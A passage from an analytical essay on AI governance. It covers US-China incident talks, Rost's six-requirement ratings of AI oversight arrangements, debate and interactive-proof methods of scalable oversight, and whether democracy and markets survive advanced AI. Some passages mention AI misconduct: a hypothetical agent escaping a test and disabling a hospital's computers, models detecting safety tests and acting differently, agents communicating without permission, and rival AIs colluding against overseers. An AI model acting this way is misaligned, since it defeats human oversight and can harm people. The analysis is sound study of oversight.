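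But the comparison favours Canada unfairly. Canada is counted among the rule-bound governments because of a directive on automated decisions, which requires federal agencies to assess the likely effects of a system, notify the people affected and give reasons. The directive does not bind private companies. Just Security judges the United States mainly by how it treats private companies, although the article reports that American agencies must also manage the risks of "high-impact" AI and abandon systems they cannot make safe. If both countries were judged by how they control their own use of AI, the difference between them would be smaller.

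The new scale also does not measure whether the rules achieve anything. A government that never intervened would have made no arbitrary interventions. The article acknowledges that Canada has not yet named an authority to oversee private companies or created specific ways to enforce its strategy against them.

By Risse's test, Canada and Japan have a stronger commitment to rights than China, some reach at home and little technological power. Just Security concedes that middle powers cannot regulate the frontier laboratories, because the companies are based elsewhere. The middle way therefore gives a country some freedom from Risse's choice between blocs when it governs how its own police or benefits offices use AI, but much less protection from a dangerous model built in California or Hangzhou.

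### Pooling capacities between states

Several governments together might meet conditions that none of them meets alone. The most important attempt at this so far is the dialogue between the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all frontier models.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents on 20 September, and that the discussion did not cover chip export controls. The first dialogue took place within the countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). After President Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced that they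 would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one has "AI".

A channel for reporting AI incidents is useful only if governments learn about the incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each country would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning, and they would probably need technical staff for the job. On 17 November it was still unclear from public statements who would run the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks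 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes during a test and shuts down the computers of a hospital in Chengdu. The company must notice that the agent was its own and then tell the federal government, though no general federal law requires it to. Officials must then decide that the incident is serious enough to report and persuade their Chinese counterparts that it was an accident. If any of these steps fails, China has to guess whether it is under attack. The channel between the two governments can fix only the last step, because talking to each other doesn't give either government the information it lacks about its own companies.

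The dialogue had produced few details by late November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in Caixin, wants the talks to also cover what developers must do before they release a system. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November.

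Bessent also announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. This would extend a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. But so far the agreement is only Bessent's account of a conversation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the meeting mentions it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

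Such channels also tend to close when governments most need them. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the countries agreed to restore it, but they then made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said on a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reports.

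The chip controls make cooperation harder still. The Commerce Department issued its new rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures. A government that uses chips to restrain foreign developers may lose the cooperation it needs to hear about their accidents. The United States is trying to keep both the controls and the cooperation by discussing AI safety and chips separately. The Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao suggested something similar in May, so the approach has some support on both sides, but it will be hard to maintain if Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold back its whole AI industry.

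Even a successful dialogue between the United States and China would not satisfy Risse, because neither government would bring the commitment to rights that he requires. Together they have most of the world's technological power and, if they chose to use it, reach over almost every frontier developer. They might prevent an accident from becoming a war, but they could also cooperate to protect their own surveillance. Risse's proposed international agreements include a ban on exporting AI for mass surveillance, but neither government has announced this as a topic.

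A partnership between the EU and the United States would fit his test better, since Europe would bring legal protections and the United States the developers. Trump's threat of tariffs over European fines makes this unlikely soon. The two governments could share test results, warnings and computing power, but a treaty could not easily extend the protection of one's courts to people in the other. People whose own government watches them with AI need judges in their own country who can order the surveillance to stop.

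## Testing arrangements by six requirements of legitimate authority

Risse's test applies to whole jurisdictions, so a single verdict on the United States covers both California's reporting law and a company's private promises. Tony Rost, who directs the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Oregon, developed a test for individual arrangements in two papers of April 2026. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (2026) draws six requirements from political theory and AI safety research and applies them to an imaginary superintelligent AI with a role in government. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses the same requirements to rate six real arrangements.

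### The six requirements

Rost treats every requirement as necessary, so an arrangement that meets five of them still has a specific defect.

| Requirement | The question Rost asks | Main theorists |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the arrangement publicly justify its decisions in terms that the people subject to them could reasonably accept? | John Rawls |
| Accountability | Can an independent body find out what the governed party did, make it explain itself and impose consequences? | Mark Bovens |
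| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct, constrain or halt the AI system? | Nate Soares and colleagues |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected by a decision effectively challenge it? | Philip Pettit |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the level where it works effectively, with room for self-government? | Andreas Follesdal, Mattias Kumm |
| Institutional resilience | Does the arrangement have backups, and would it fail gradually under stress? | Elinor Ostrom, James Scott |

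Legitimacy in this sense requires more than good decisions. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing best gives someone the right to rule. For Pettit, a powerful actor dominates people if it could interfere in their lives at will, even if it never does, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated. Corrigibility comes from AI safety research, where it describes a system that cooperates with correction and shutdown despite having reasons to resist. Rost extends the idea to institutions by asking whether anyone has the authority to order the correction.

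Like Risse's conditions, the six requirements leave out speed. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* warns that AI generates decisions faster than any court could review them, which would defeat oversight even if a judge could understand every decision.

### Six arrangements and 36 ratings

Rost uses structured, focused comparison, a method the political scientists Alexander George and Andrew Bennett described in a 2005 book. The comparison is structured because the researcher asks the same questions about every case, and focused because the researcher examines only the aspects those questions cover. The method cannot show how much any one factor matters, but it lets critics identify the exact answer they think is wrong.

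Rost chose arrangements that differ in level of government, design, field and the capability of the AI they govern. He rated each one on a four-point scale. "Strained" means an arrangement meets a requirement only in part and cannot repair the weakness without reform. "Failing" means no working mechanism meets the core of the requirement. He ordered the cases by capability asymmetry, from software that any statistician could check to frontier models.

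| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in American state courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| AI medical devices under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| The EU's AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
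| Nuclear inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| Voluntary commitments by frontier developers | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The FDA meets the six requirements better than any other arrangement that governs AI. It had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025 and can recall any of them. It also lets manufacturers agree with it in advance on changes they may make to a device, so that only other changes need a new review. Rost suggests that frontier developers could be regulated the same way, with a regulator intervening whenever a model passed an agreed threshold. The FDA's weak point is resilience, because it has lost about 15% of its workforce while applications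 are increasing.

Rost included the IAEA because many people propose an "IAEA for AI", even though it does not govern AI and so breaks his rule for choosing cases. He left it out when he compared the cases by capability. Its inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material without being as clever as the engineers they inspect. An AI evaluator can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. This is a serious objection to using the IAEA's methods to test models, though inspectors could still count the chips in a data centre.

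The European ratings are out of date. Rost made them before the Commission could enforce its rules for frontier models, and much of his evidence concerns member states that were slow to name their national authorities.

### Sentencing software and company promises

Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It predicts this about as well as untrained volunteers do. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, but its developer keeps the formula secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS but required written warnings about its limitations and forbade judges to let its score determine a sentence.

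Rost rates three requirements as strained: legitimacy, because the court could not examine the method it was approving; accountability, because nobody systematically investigates the software's errors; and non-domination, because a defendant can challenge the score only through an ordinary appeal, even though the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Rost rates the other three as adequate because courts and states can restrict or replace the software, each state decides for itself whether to use it, and states use different programs, so one faulty program cannot distort sentencing nationwide.

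Rost may be too optimistic in thinking that forced disclosure would solve most of the legitimacy problem and that a formal right to contest scores would deal with domination. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people anchored on the risk scores they saw. Their decisions became no more accurate, and in some conditions the racial disparity widened. It also cites a 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a risk tool, then drifted back towards their earlier practice. Disclosure makes it possible to evaluate a score, but judges may still defer to it or ignore it.

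The voluntary commitments include the frontier developers' own safety policies and the promises they made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Rost credits the companies with doing more for safety than any law required. He still rates the arrangement as failing on four requirements:

- Legitimacy fails because no legislature authorised the commitments, and the companies decide what counts as a risk and how to test for it.
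- Accountability fails because outsiders learn only what a company discloses, no body can demand an explanation and none can impose consequences. When Anthropic changed its policy in May 2025, critics thought the new version weaker but could do nothing about it.
- Non-domination fails because people affected by a model's release have no way to contest it.
- Resilience fails because nothing outside a company takes over if its internal safety work collapses. Rost's example is OpenAI, which dissolved a safety team in 2024.

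Rost rates subsidiarity as strained because each company applies its policy worldwide, whatever local people prefer, though he admits that the requirement hardly fits a private arrangement. He also rates corrigibility as strained, because companies can correct their own models. But his question was whether *outsiders* can correct them, and by that standard the commitments should fail, as he concedes a reviewer might argue. He fails Britain's AI Security Institute because it cannot compel a developer to do anything. The developers it tests can also correct their own models, so he seems to have counted self-correction in one case and not the other.

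Later events only partly support Rost's description. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 fit it, since the company decided for itself when to stop and resume. But Rost also wrote that no institution could compel a frontier developer to withdraw a model, and two months later the Commerce Department compelled Anthropic to withdraw one.

### When disclosure stops working

Rost uses the six cases to distinguish six kinds of opacity, or reasons why an overseer cannot see what is going on:

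- Proprietary opacity: a company hides something that outsiders could understand, as with COMPAS.
- Complexity: there is too much to review, as with the FDA's growing list of devices.
- Regulatory opacity: technical committees turn legal terms such as "fairness" into detailed standards that the public never debated, as happens under the AI Act.
- Epistemic opacity: no known method can verify the claim in question, such as the claim that a model lacks a certain ability.
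- Adversarial opacity: the AI system detects a test and behaves differently during it.
- Self-referential opacity: a company writes the rules, runs the tests and interprets the results.

Disclosure solves proprietary opacity and helps somewhat with complexity and regulatory opacity, but Rost argues that it does not solve the other three kinds. His best evidence, on adversarial opacity, is a March 2026 report by Sambhav Maheshwari and Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to which frontier models detect safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy. An evaluator with full access to such a model's weights might still not know how it would behave after release.

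### Cognitive comparability

The ratings rest on Rost's more general claim that theories of governance assume "cognitive comparability". This means that governors and governed think in broadly similar ways, so overseers can independently evaluate what they oversee. Nobody had reason to state this assumption while all the parties were human.

Oversight of central banks depends on the assumption that overseers can evaluate those they oversee. Few legislators could set interest rates well, but with help from staff economists they can see whether the bank met its inflation target. They can also question its governor and choose a different one next time, even if the bank is secretive about its reasoning. Rost calls this kind of capability asymmetry bounded. It becomes radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the other party well enough for such checks to work.

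Rost calls reasoning incomprehensible only if people could not follow it even with full access and unlimited patience. Radical asymmetry therefore differs from secrecy, and also from the difficulty of a judge's 200-page opinion, which a diligent reader can follow. Rost accepts that much of the legitimacy problem would become an engineering problem if better tools for interpreting AI could make a system's reasoning understandable.

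To test the assumption, Rost imagines giving an AI that is far more capable than any human institution authority over a limited public task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep all their other powers, can override or dissolve the AI's authority, and must renew its mandate periodically. He also assumes the AI is at least trying to do its job. Even then, he finds that the arrangement fails four of the six requirements for structural reasons.

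| Requirement | Why it fails | What might repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens cannot judge reasons that they cannot follow | A new theory of justification |
| Non-domination | A legal right to override the AI is worth little if people cannot use it against a more capable opponent | A new theory of what control means |
| Subsidiarity | The AI's success, emergencies and vague boundaries all tend to expand its mandate | Constitutional limits, crisis rules written in advance and independent judges of the boundaries |
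| Resilience | A single authority is a single point of failure | Several AI systems that check one another |

Institutional design might therefore repair the failures of subsidiarity and resilience, but Rost thinks that legitimacy and non-domination need political theory that does not yet exist. He calls the problems with accountability and corrigibility contingent because technical progress might solve them. He also expects legitimacy, accountability and non-domination to fail together, because all three depend on people's ability to evaluate the AI, and they could not evaluate an incomprehensible one. A central bank, by contrast, can be weak on one of the three and strong on another.

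An obvious objection is that Rost built the conclusion into his premises. He applied requirements designed for humans to something he had defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same requirements give varied results for existing institutions, so he did not rig them to fail everything. This does not fully answer the objection, because he defines asymmetry as radical when it is wide enough to break the mechanisms of oversight, which makes it true by definition that radical asymmetry breaks them. His analysis is more useful for showing which mechanisms depend on understanding. It cannot settle whether any real system will become incomprehensible in his sense, which is an empirical question.

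In the imaginary case, the AI also governs people, whereas the European Commission and the FDA are people governing AI. A human regulator can give reasons that citizens understand even when nobody understands how the model works, such as "We kept this system off the market because nobody could show that it was safe." The legitimacy failure is therefore less certain when AI is only being regulated, although regulators who rely on AI for their own decisions would gradually move towards Rost's imaginary case.

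### The same problem for all three traditions

If Rost is right, switching from one governing tradition to another would not solve the problem. A European official inspecting a model's weights, a Chinese official considering whether to stop a training run and an American insurer setting a premium have different options, but none of them can act sensibly without knowing how dangerous the model is.

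The claim that no tradition could govern transformative AI needs a reason that does not depend on what any country's institutions lack today, and this argument provides one. But the argument covers only AI that exceeds its overseers across a broad range of subjects. A system could transform the economy by running laboratories or factories and still produce results that people can check.

The traditions would also deal differently with their ignorance of how AI works. Rost points out that a regulator can shut down a system without understanding it. A law or a ministry could go further and forbid the release of any model until its developer proved it safe. Market-led governance cannot easily impose such a rule, because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. However, if nobody can prove that a very capable model is safe, requiring proof amounts to a ban, and a government would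 have to be willing to give up the model's benefits.

### How much the ratings show

The ratings do not directly assess state coordination, because none of Rost's six cases comes from that tradition. He left out China because he could not read its regulations in Chinese. Including China, which combines strong authority with weak restraint, could have helped show which requirements depend on strong institutions.

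In Rost's sample, the most capable AI systems are also under the weakest institutions. Sentencing software has three strained or failing ratings, the FDA one, the AI Act three, the British institute four and the voluntary commitments six. This might mean that more capable AI is harder to govern, but the commitments may do badly because they are voluntary, and the other four counts show little trend. Rost acknowledges this and adds that ordering the institutions by age would fit the ratings about as well as ordering them by capability.

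Rost also reports that legitimacy and non-domination weaken more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. If this pattern holds, governments could use it to identify which problems better institutions can fix, but the margin is very small. Among the five arrangements that govern AI, legitimacy and non-domination are strained or failing in four cases each, accountability and resilience in three, corrigibility in two and subsidiarity in one. He considers the AI Act's resilience rating borderline, and lowering it by one step would put resilience level with legitimacy.

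Legitimacy may also suffer for simpler reasons. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) attributes the problem partly to opacity, but also to private companies that set public rules and to agencies that automate decisions in ways that weaken explanations and appeals. Legislators could address the last two causes without understanding a superhuman mind.

Rost made all the ratings himself, using a framework he designed. Single-author comparisons are common, and he published his criteria so that others could repeat the ratings. The democracy-rating project V-Dem, by contrast, uses many experts and a statistical model that measures how much they disagree. Rost calls the patterns he found hypotheses and says the most important next step is to use independent raters.

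He also states what would count against these claims. The claim about which requirements weaken first would be wrong if accountability and corrigibility stayed strong over highly capable AI, or if legitimacy and non-domination failed first where the asymmetry was small. Sentencing software is close to being a counterexample of the second kind, since it strains legitimacy and non-domination while corrigibility remains adequate. The only reason it isn't one is that those two requirements are strained rather than failing.

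The claim about opacity would be wrong if disclosure were enough to restore oversight of a frontier system, or if a simple system had adversarial or self-referential opacity. The second kind of counterexample should be easy to find, since a company that sells a basic program for sorting job applications can write its own ethics rules and audit itself. Some ordinary secrecy also exists at the frontier, such as Anthropic's redactions of METR's study. Rost suggests a better hypothesis for future work, that disclosure fails when a system adapts to its overseers, regardless of the system's capability. On this view, people could govern a powerful climate model through disclosure, but not a weaker system that behaved strategically.

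The European AI Office may provide a fairer test of whether capability or institutional design explains Rost's results. Unlike any arrangement in his sample, it now has strong legal powers over frontier models. If it uses them well and independent raters find its accountability strong, weak institutions would look like the better explanation.

### Relying on rival experts and AI tools

People constantly depend on experts they cannot check. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that this is rational because experts belong to a community whose members criticise one another. The philosopher Alvin Goldman listed signs an outsider can use to choose between experts, such as how well they argue against rivals, whether other experts agree with them, their past accuracy and their conflicts of interest. Rost replies that a frontier AI has no such community, and that its track record comes largely from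 tests it can learn to game.

But several companies build models of similar ability, so an overseer could set one AI against another. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using judges who were not experts on the topics. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. When groups of judges decided by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

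These results show that rival advisers can help people who could not have judged the matter alone. The judgments are still far less reliable than a safety regulator needs, because guessing between two statements would be right half the time. When weaker AI models replaced the human judges, rival advisers brought no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes lowered accuracy. However, some of those models had less room to improve, such as GPT-5.2, which began one test at about 85% accuracy.

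Weak judges may do better with a format other than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers worked through their disagreements step by step instead of debating. The weakest AI judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while the stronger judges did slightly worse. But no method has solved the underlying problem that oversight becomes less reliable as the overseen system grows stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments with four oversight games, in which every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger, though debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability.

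Rival AI systems may also make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar data, or they may cooperate when they should be checking each other. The agents in the Hugging Face attack communicated without permission, so an overseer cannot assume that AI systems will stay independent.

Overseers sometimes don't need to trust an adviser, because checking an answer may be much easier than producing it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person with limited time can safely accept a claim from a far more capable AI. The person asks for details and checks them one at a time. Every check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI answers.

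Suppose an AI has multiplied two huge tables of numbers. A well-known random test catches a wrong result at least half the time and takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. If a person carries out five such tests correctly, the chance that a wrong result passes all of them is at most 1 in 32, or about 3%. But each test also gives a tired person another chance to reject a correct result by mistake, so more tests are not always better. If the person does each test correctly 98% of the time, a correct result passes all five about 90% of the time.

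This counts against the strongest version of Rost's claim, since the person doesn't need to understand how the AI reached its answer. Zhang and colleagues proved their results mathematically, but their simulations used AI models in place of people. The method also requires a claim that is definitely true or false and a test with a known chance of catching an error. Nobody has such a test for what a safety regulator most needs to know, which is whether a model will behave after release as it did during evaluation.

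Some human expertise therefore remains necessary even with good tools. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) argues that when an AI makes a recommendation with serious consequences, someone must be able to ask what it optimised, which evidence it left out and whether it answered the right question. If nobody can, a government could restrict the AI to tasks whose results people can check. Rost proposes a similar limit for his imaginary authority. Such a limit would make oversight easier, but it would rule out many of the tasks people would most want a more capable mind for.

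## Would democracy and markets keep working under advanced AI?

Risse and Rost ask whether institutions can control AI. AI could also change the conditions that make those institutions work. A president who loses an election has to leave partly because soldiers and officials would stop obeying him, and he might be able to stay if machines did their jobs. Markets produce what people can pay for, and most people get their money by working, so markets might stop meeting their needs if AI replaced their labor.

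In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib argue that democracy and markets would keep working. They use "liberalism" to mean a market economy with a democratic government that corrects the market's failures. They examine the assumptions behind the standard arguments for markets and democracy, asking whether transformative AI, explosive industrial growth or the settlement of space would make them false. They find that most of the assumptions would still hold and that some of the arguments would become stronger, but they accept that the institutions will need changes, perhaps radical ones.

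Some who expect democracy and markets to keep working under advanced AI compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx. Marx saw that industry was concentrating wealth and holding down wages, but he expected a crisis that would end capitalism, and instead voters in the industrial democracies built welfare states. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because factory owners needed workers, who could strike as well as vote. If votes alone produced the welfare state, they could do so again, but if they worked only because strikes backed them up, AI that replaced workers would remove that leverage.

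### What markets do that a planner might not

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners cannot run an economy well because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. AI seems to weaken this argument, since it can process far more data than Soviet planners could. Goldstein and Salib reply that planners would also need people to reveal what they want, which people often cannot put into words. A commuter who pays extra for a train that is half an hour faster shows how much that time is worth to her, even though she might not have been able to tell a planner.

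An AI that had studied millions of such purchases might predict the next one quite accurately. Its predictions would be least reliable for new products, and its data would go out of date if the planner abolished the market that produced it. How well AI can predict choices people have never faced is an empirical question, and the answer may change as models improve.

Economists have also proved that a competitive market, under ideal conditions, reaches an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Goldstein and Salib conclude that even a perfect AI planner could not improve on such a market for everyone, except by being cheaper to run. But the proof assumes there is no monopoly or pollution, and it does not show that the outcome is fair. A person with nothing to sell can starve even when the market is efficient. Goldstein and Salib rely on democratic governments to tax and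 redistribute, so their defence of markets depends on their defence of democracy.

Goldstein and Salib expect AI to reduce some market failures. A thousand neighbours of a noisy factory cannot easily negotiate with it today, but AI agents could bargain for each of them at almost no cost. Monopoly is a harder problem because few companies can afford to build frontier models. Goldstein and Salib point out that governments can break up monopolies, as the United States did with Standard Oil. But the Supreme Court ordered that break-up in 1911, 41 years after the company was founded. A monopolist whose AI kept improving itself might need much less time to become too powerful to break up.

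Competition encourages innovation because a firm with a better product takes customers from its rivals. This would still work if AI did the inventing, as long as firms had rivals. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, described a threat to that competition in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with Gultasli. A developer might use its best systems only for its own research, instead of selling access to them, to pull further ahead. Invention would then speed up while competition disappeared. Several developers have so far stayed close in capability, but that could change if AI took over most of the research.

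### Why rulers pay for public goods

A public good, such as clean air or a scientific discovery, benefits everybody. Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003, explains why democracies provide more public goods. The explanation doesn't depend on democratic leaders being kinder. Every ruler needs the support of some minimum number of people, called the winning coalition. Its members come from the selectorate, everyone with a formal say in who rules. Under majority rule, the coalition is just over half the voters. A dictator may let millions vote and still depend on a few hundred officers.

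Suppose a country has 100,000 adults, all of them in the selectorate, and its ruler has a budget of 1,000,000. He can spend it on a public good worth 100 to each person, or divide it among his supporters. Each supporter gets more from a direct payment only if the ruler needs fewer than 10,000 of them.

| Supporters the ruler needs | Direct payment to each | Value of the public good to each | What supporters prefer |
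|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | 100 | Payment |
| 5,000 | 200 | 100 | Payment |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | No difference |
| 50,001 (a majority) | About 20 | 100 | Public good |

The public good would be worth 10 million to the whole country, ten times what it costs. A ruler who needs only 5,000 supporters will still pay them instead and leave the other 95,000 adults with nothing. His supporters also have a reason to stay loyal. If a rival also needs 5,000 supporters and could choose them from all 100,000 adults, a supporter who changes sides has only a 1 in 20 chance of a place in the new coalition.

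Suppose a general needs 12,000 soldiers, police and officials to govern the country. Direct payments would give each of them about 83, so he funds the public good instead. If AI replaces all but 500 of them, he can pay each remaining supporter 2,000, so he stops funding the public good.

Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why the theory would stop applying to democracies, and they are right if we take the size of the winning coalition as given, as the theory does. An elected president of this country then needs 50,001 votes, however many soldiers she has. But in practice, an election binds a president only if enough people would refuse to work for her after she lost. If machines would obey her regardless, she might need only the few people who maintain them.

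Technology could also make public goods more attractive to rulers. If AI made the public good worth 1,000 to each person at the same cost, only a ruler who needed fewer than 1,000 supporters would do better with direct payments. Even a fairly narrow dictatorship might then provide excellent medicine. It would have much less reason to allow a free press, a public good that threatens the ruler.

### Elections as a promise and a way to correct mistakes

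The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson see democracy as a way for the rich to make the poor a promise they can believe. Suppose the rich face a revolt and promise to pay the poor 40 a year. Revolt is possible only about one year in ten, and the poor expect the rich to pay only in those years, so the promise is worth an average of 4 a year. If the poor expect 20 a year from revolting, after allowing for the damage and the risk of defeat, they will revolt. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because they are a majority and can keep voting for the payments in years when they can't revolt.

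If AI surveillance made revolt impossible, the rich would no longer have a reason to extend the vote to prevent one. People who already had the vote would be safer, since taking it away requires broad consent or a coup. Goldstein and Salib doubt that revolt will become impossible. They suggest that ordinary citizens may get cheap, powerful weapons, and that the AI agents protecting a government may have their own goals and want a share of its wealth.

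Neither possibility is very reassuring. A government that fears its citizens' weapons has a strong reason to watch those citizens more closely. AI agents that bargained with the rich would be acting in their own interest and could agree to leave poor people out. Such bargaining also becomes less likely as developers get better at making AI obedient.

Goldstein and Salib have a stronger argument, which is that democracy can correct errors. Voters can remove the people in charge when they notice that things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best. This would matter more in a future that nobody can predict, especially if longer lives let bad dictators stay in power longer.

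But voters must be able to tell that things are going badly, and Rost doubts they could if AI became incomprehensible to them. They would notice lost jobs or power cuts, but perhaps not a slow loss of control. They also need time. Davidson told Gultasli that technology might advance about ten times faster than in the past, so a four-year term could bring forty years' worth of change. He wants to speed up democratic institutions with AI instead of giving one leader more power. For example, AI negotiators could draft an arms agreement in a day and leave the final decision to elected governments. But ministers could not examine thousands of possible agreements themselves, so they would depend heavily on the AI's summary.

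Goldstein and Salib concede that one argument for democracy will get weaker. If three voters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, and larger groups do even better. This advantage shrinks if technology makes each individual very accurate. If most voters consulted the same AI system, they would make the same mistakes, and counting their votes would add almost no information.

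They also accept that elections would break down if every AI system had a vote, because whoever could afford the most computing power could create the most voters. Their suggestions include denying the vote to AI systems that serve only a particular person, capping the share of votes that AI can cast, and limiting how fast AI may reproduce. Many of these rules would probably have to be in the constitution so that an ordinary majority could not remove them.

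### If governments no longer need workers

People could also lose control of society without a coup or an AI rebellion. Jan Kulveit and his colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for this in 2025. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most jobs, companies replace workers to keep up with their competitors, and governments replace officials. Governments then get more of their revenue from AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens. AI companies use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which makes them even richer.

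*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, contrasts them with older accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control. It points out that the newer scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, but unemployment bad enough to disempower most people might also cause unrest that interrupts investment in AI.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sympathetic critique, accepts that culture could change dangerously once societies no longer need people to be productive. It argues that these scenarios still depend on misaligned AI (AI that pursues the wrong goals) and are much less worrying than AI that deliberately seeks power. But an obedient AI would carry out layoffs that its owner felt forced to make by competition, so aligning each AI with its owner would not remove that pressure.

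Goldstein and Salib question whether human labour would lose its value. Suppose an hour of computing could either do a company's accounts or earn $500 by designing a drug. The company would then pay a person up to $500 to do the accounts, even if the work took all week. Wages would collapse if computing became so plentiful that an hour of it was worth only $2. They could also fall below what people need to live on if AI competed with people for energy or land. The outcome depends on how fast the supply of computing grows compared with the valuable work available for it, which nobody can yet measure for an economy with transformative AI.

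If wages collapse, Goldstein and Salib expect voters to demand redistribution. An elected government would find it hard to ignore a majority without work. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* is less confident. German unemployment was just over 30% in 1933, the year Hitler took power, and trust in political institutions fell in Portugal, Greece and Spain as unemployment rose during the eurozone crisis. However, American unemployment was about 25% in 1933, and Congress created Social Security two years later. Mass unemployment puts democracy at risk, but it does not determine whether democracy survives. The risk may be greatest in the years before voters have secured a new source of income.

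Redistribution would also help keep the economy working for people, because they would still be customers. But it would have to be large. AI companies also buy chips and electricity, so households could live comfortably while their share of total spending kept shrinking, and with it their influence on what the economy produces.

### Oil states and AI states

The gradual disempowerment argument draws on research into rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens' work. According to this research, a government that does not need its people's taxes has little reason to give them a say.

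Goldstein and Salib reply that an AI economy would not fit rentier state theory. The economist Hazem Beblawi defined a rentier state as one that gets most of its income from abroad, with only a small part of the population helping to generate it. Gulf governments, for example, own the oil and need few citizens to help extract it. But in today's democracies, AI profits would come from private companies at home, whose owners could refuse to pay taxes or threaten to stop production, much as workers can strike.

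Beblawi's definition does not settle the matter, because a government might neglect its citizens for similar reasons without meeting it. The more important question is how many people could cut off the government's money. Goldstein and Salib list four possible ownership patterns, which would have quite different effects:

| Who owns the AI? | Who gets the income first? | Who could withhold revenue from the government? |
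|---|---|---|
| The government | The government | Almost nobody outside it |
| A few competing companies | Their shareholders | A small number of managers and large investors |
| Much of the population, through cheap models | Many citizens | Many citizens, if they acted together |
| The AI systems themselves | The AI systems | The AI systems |

Ordinary citizens have strong economic leverage only in the third case. Goldstein and Salib reply that redistribution would spread ownership, and that narrow ownership may not matter in a democracy because voters could heavily tax or even seize a company that owned all the AI. But a government that can easily seize the AI does not need its owners' cooperation. This weakens their comparison with a strike, since striking workers withhold their labour, while the servers can keep running over their owners' objections. Citizens would then depend on their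 votes and have little economic leverage to back them up.

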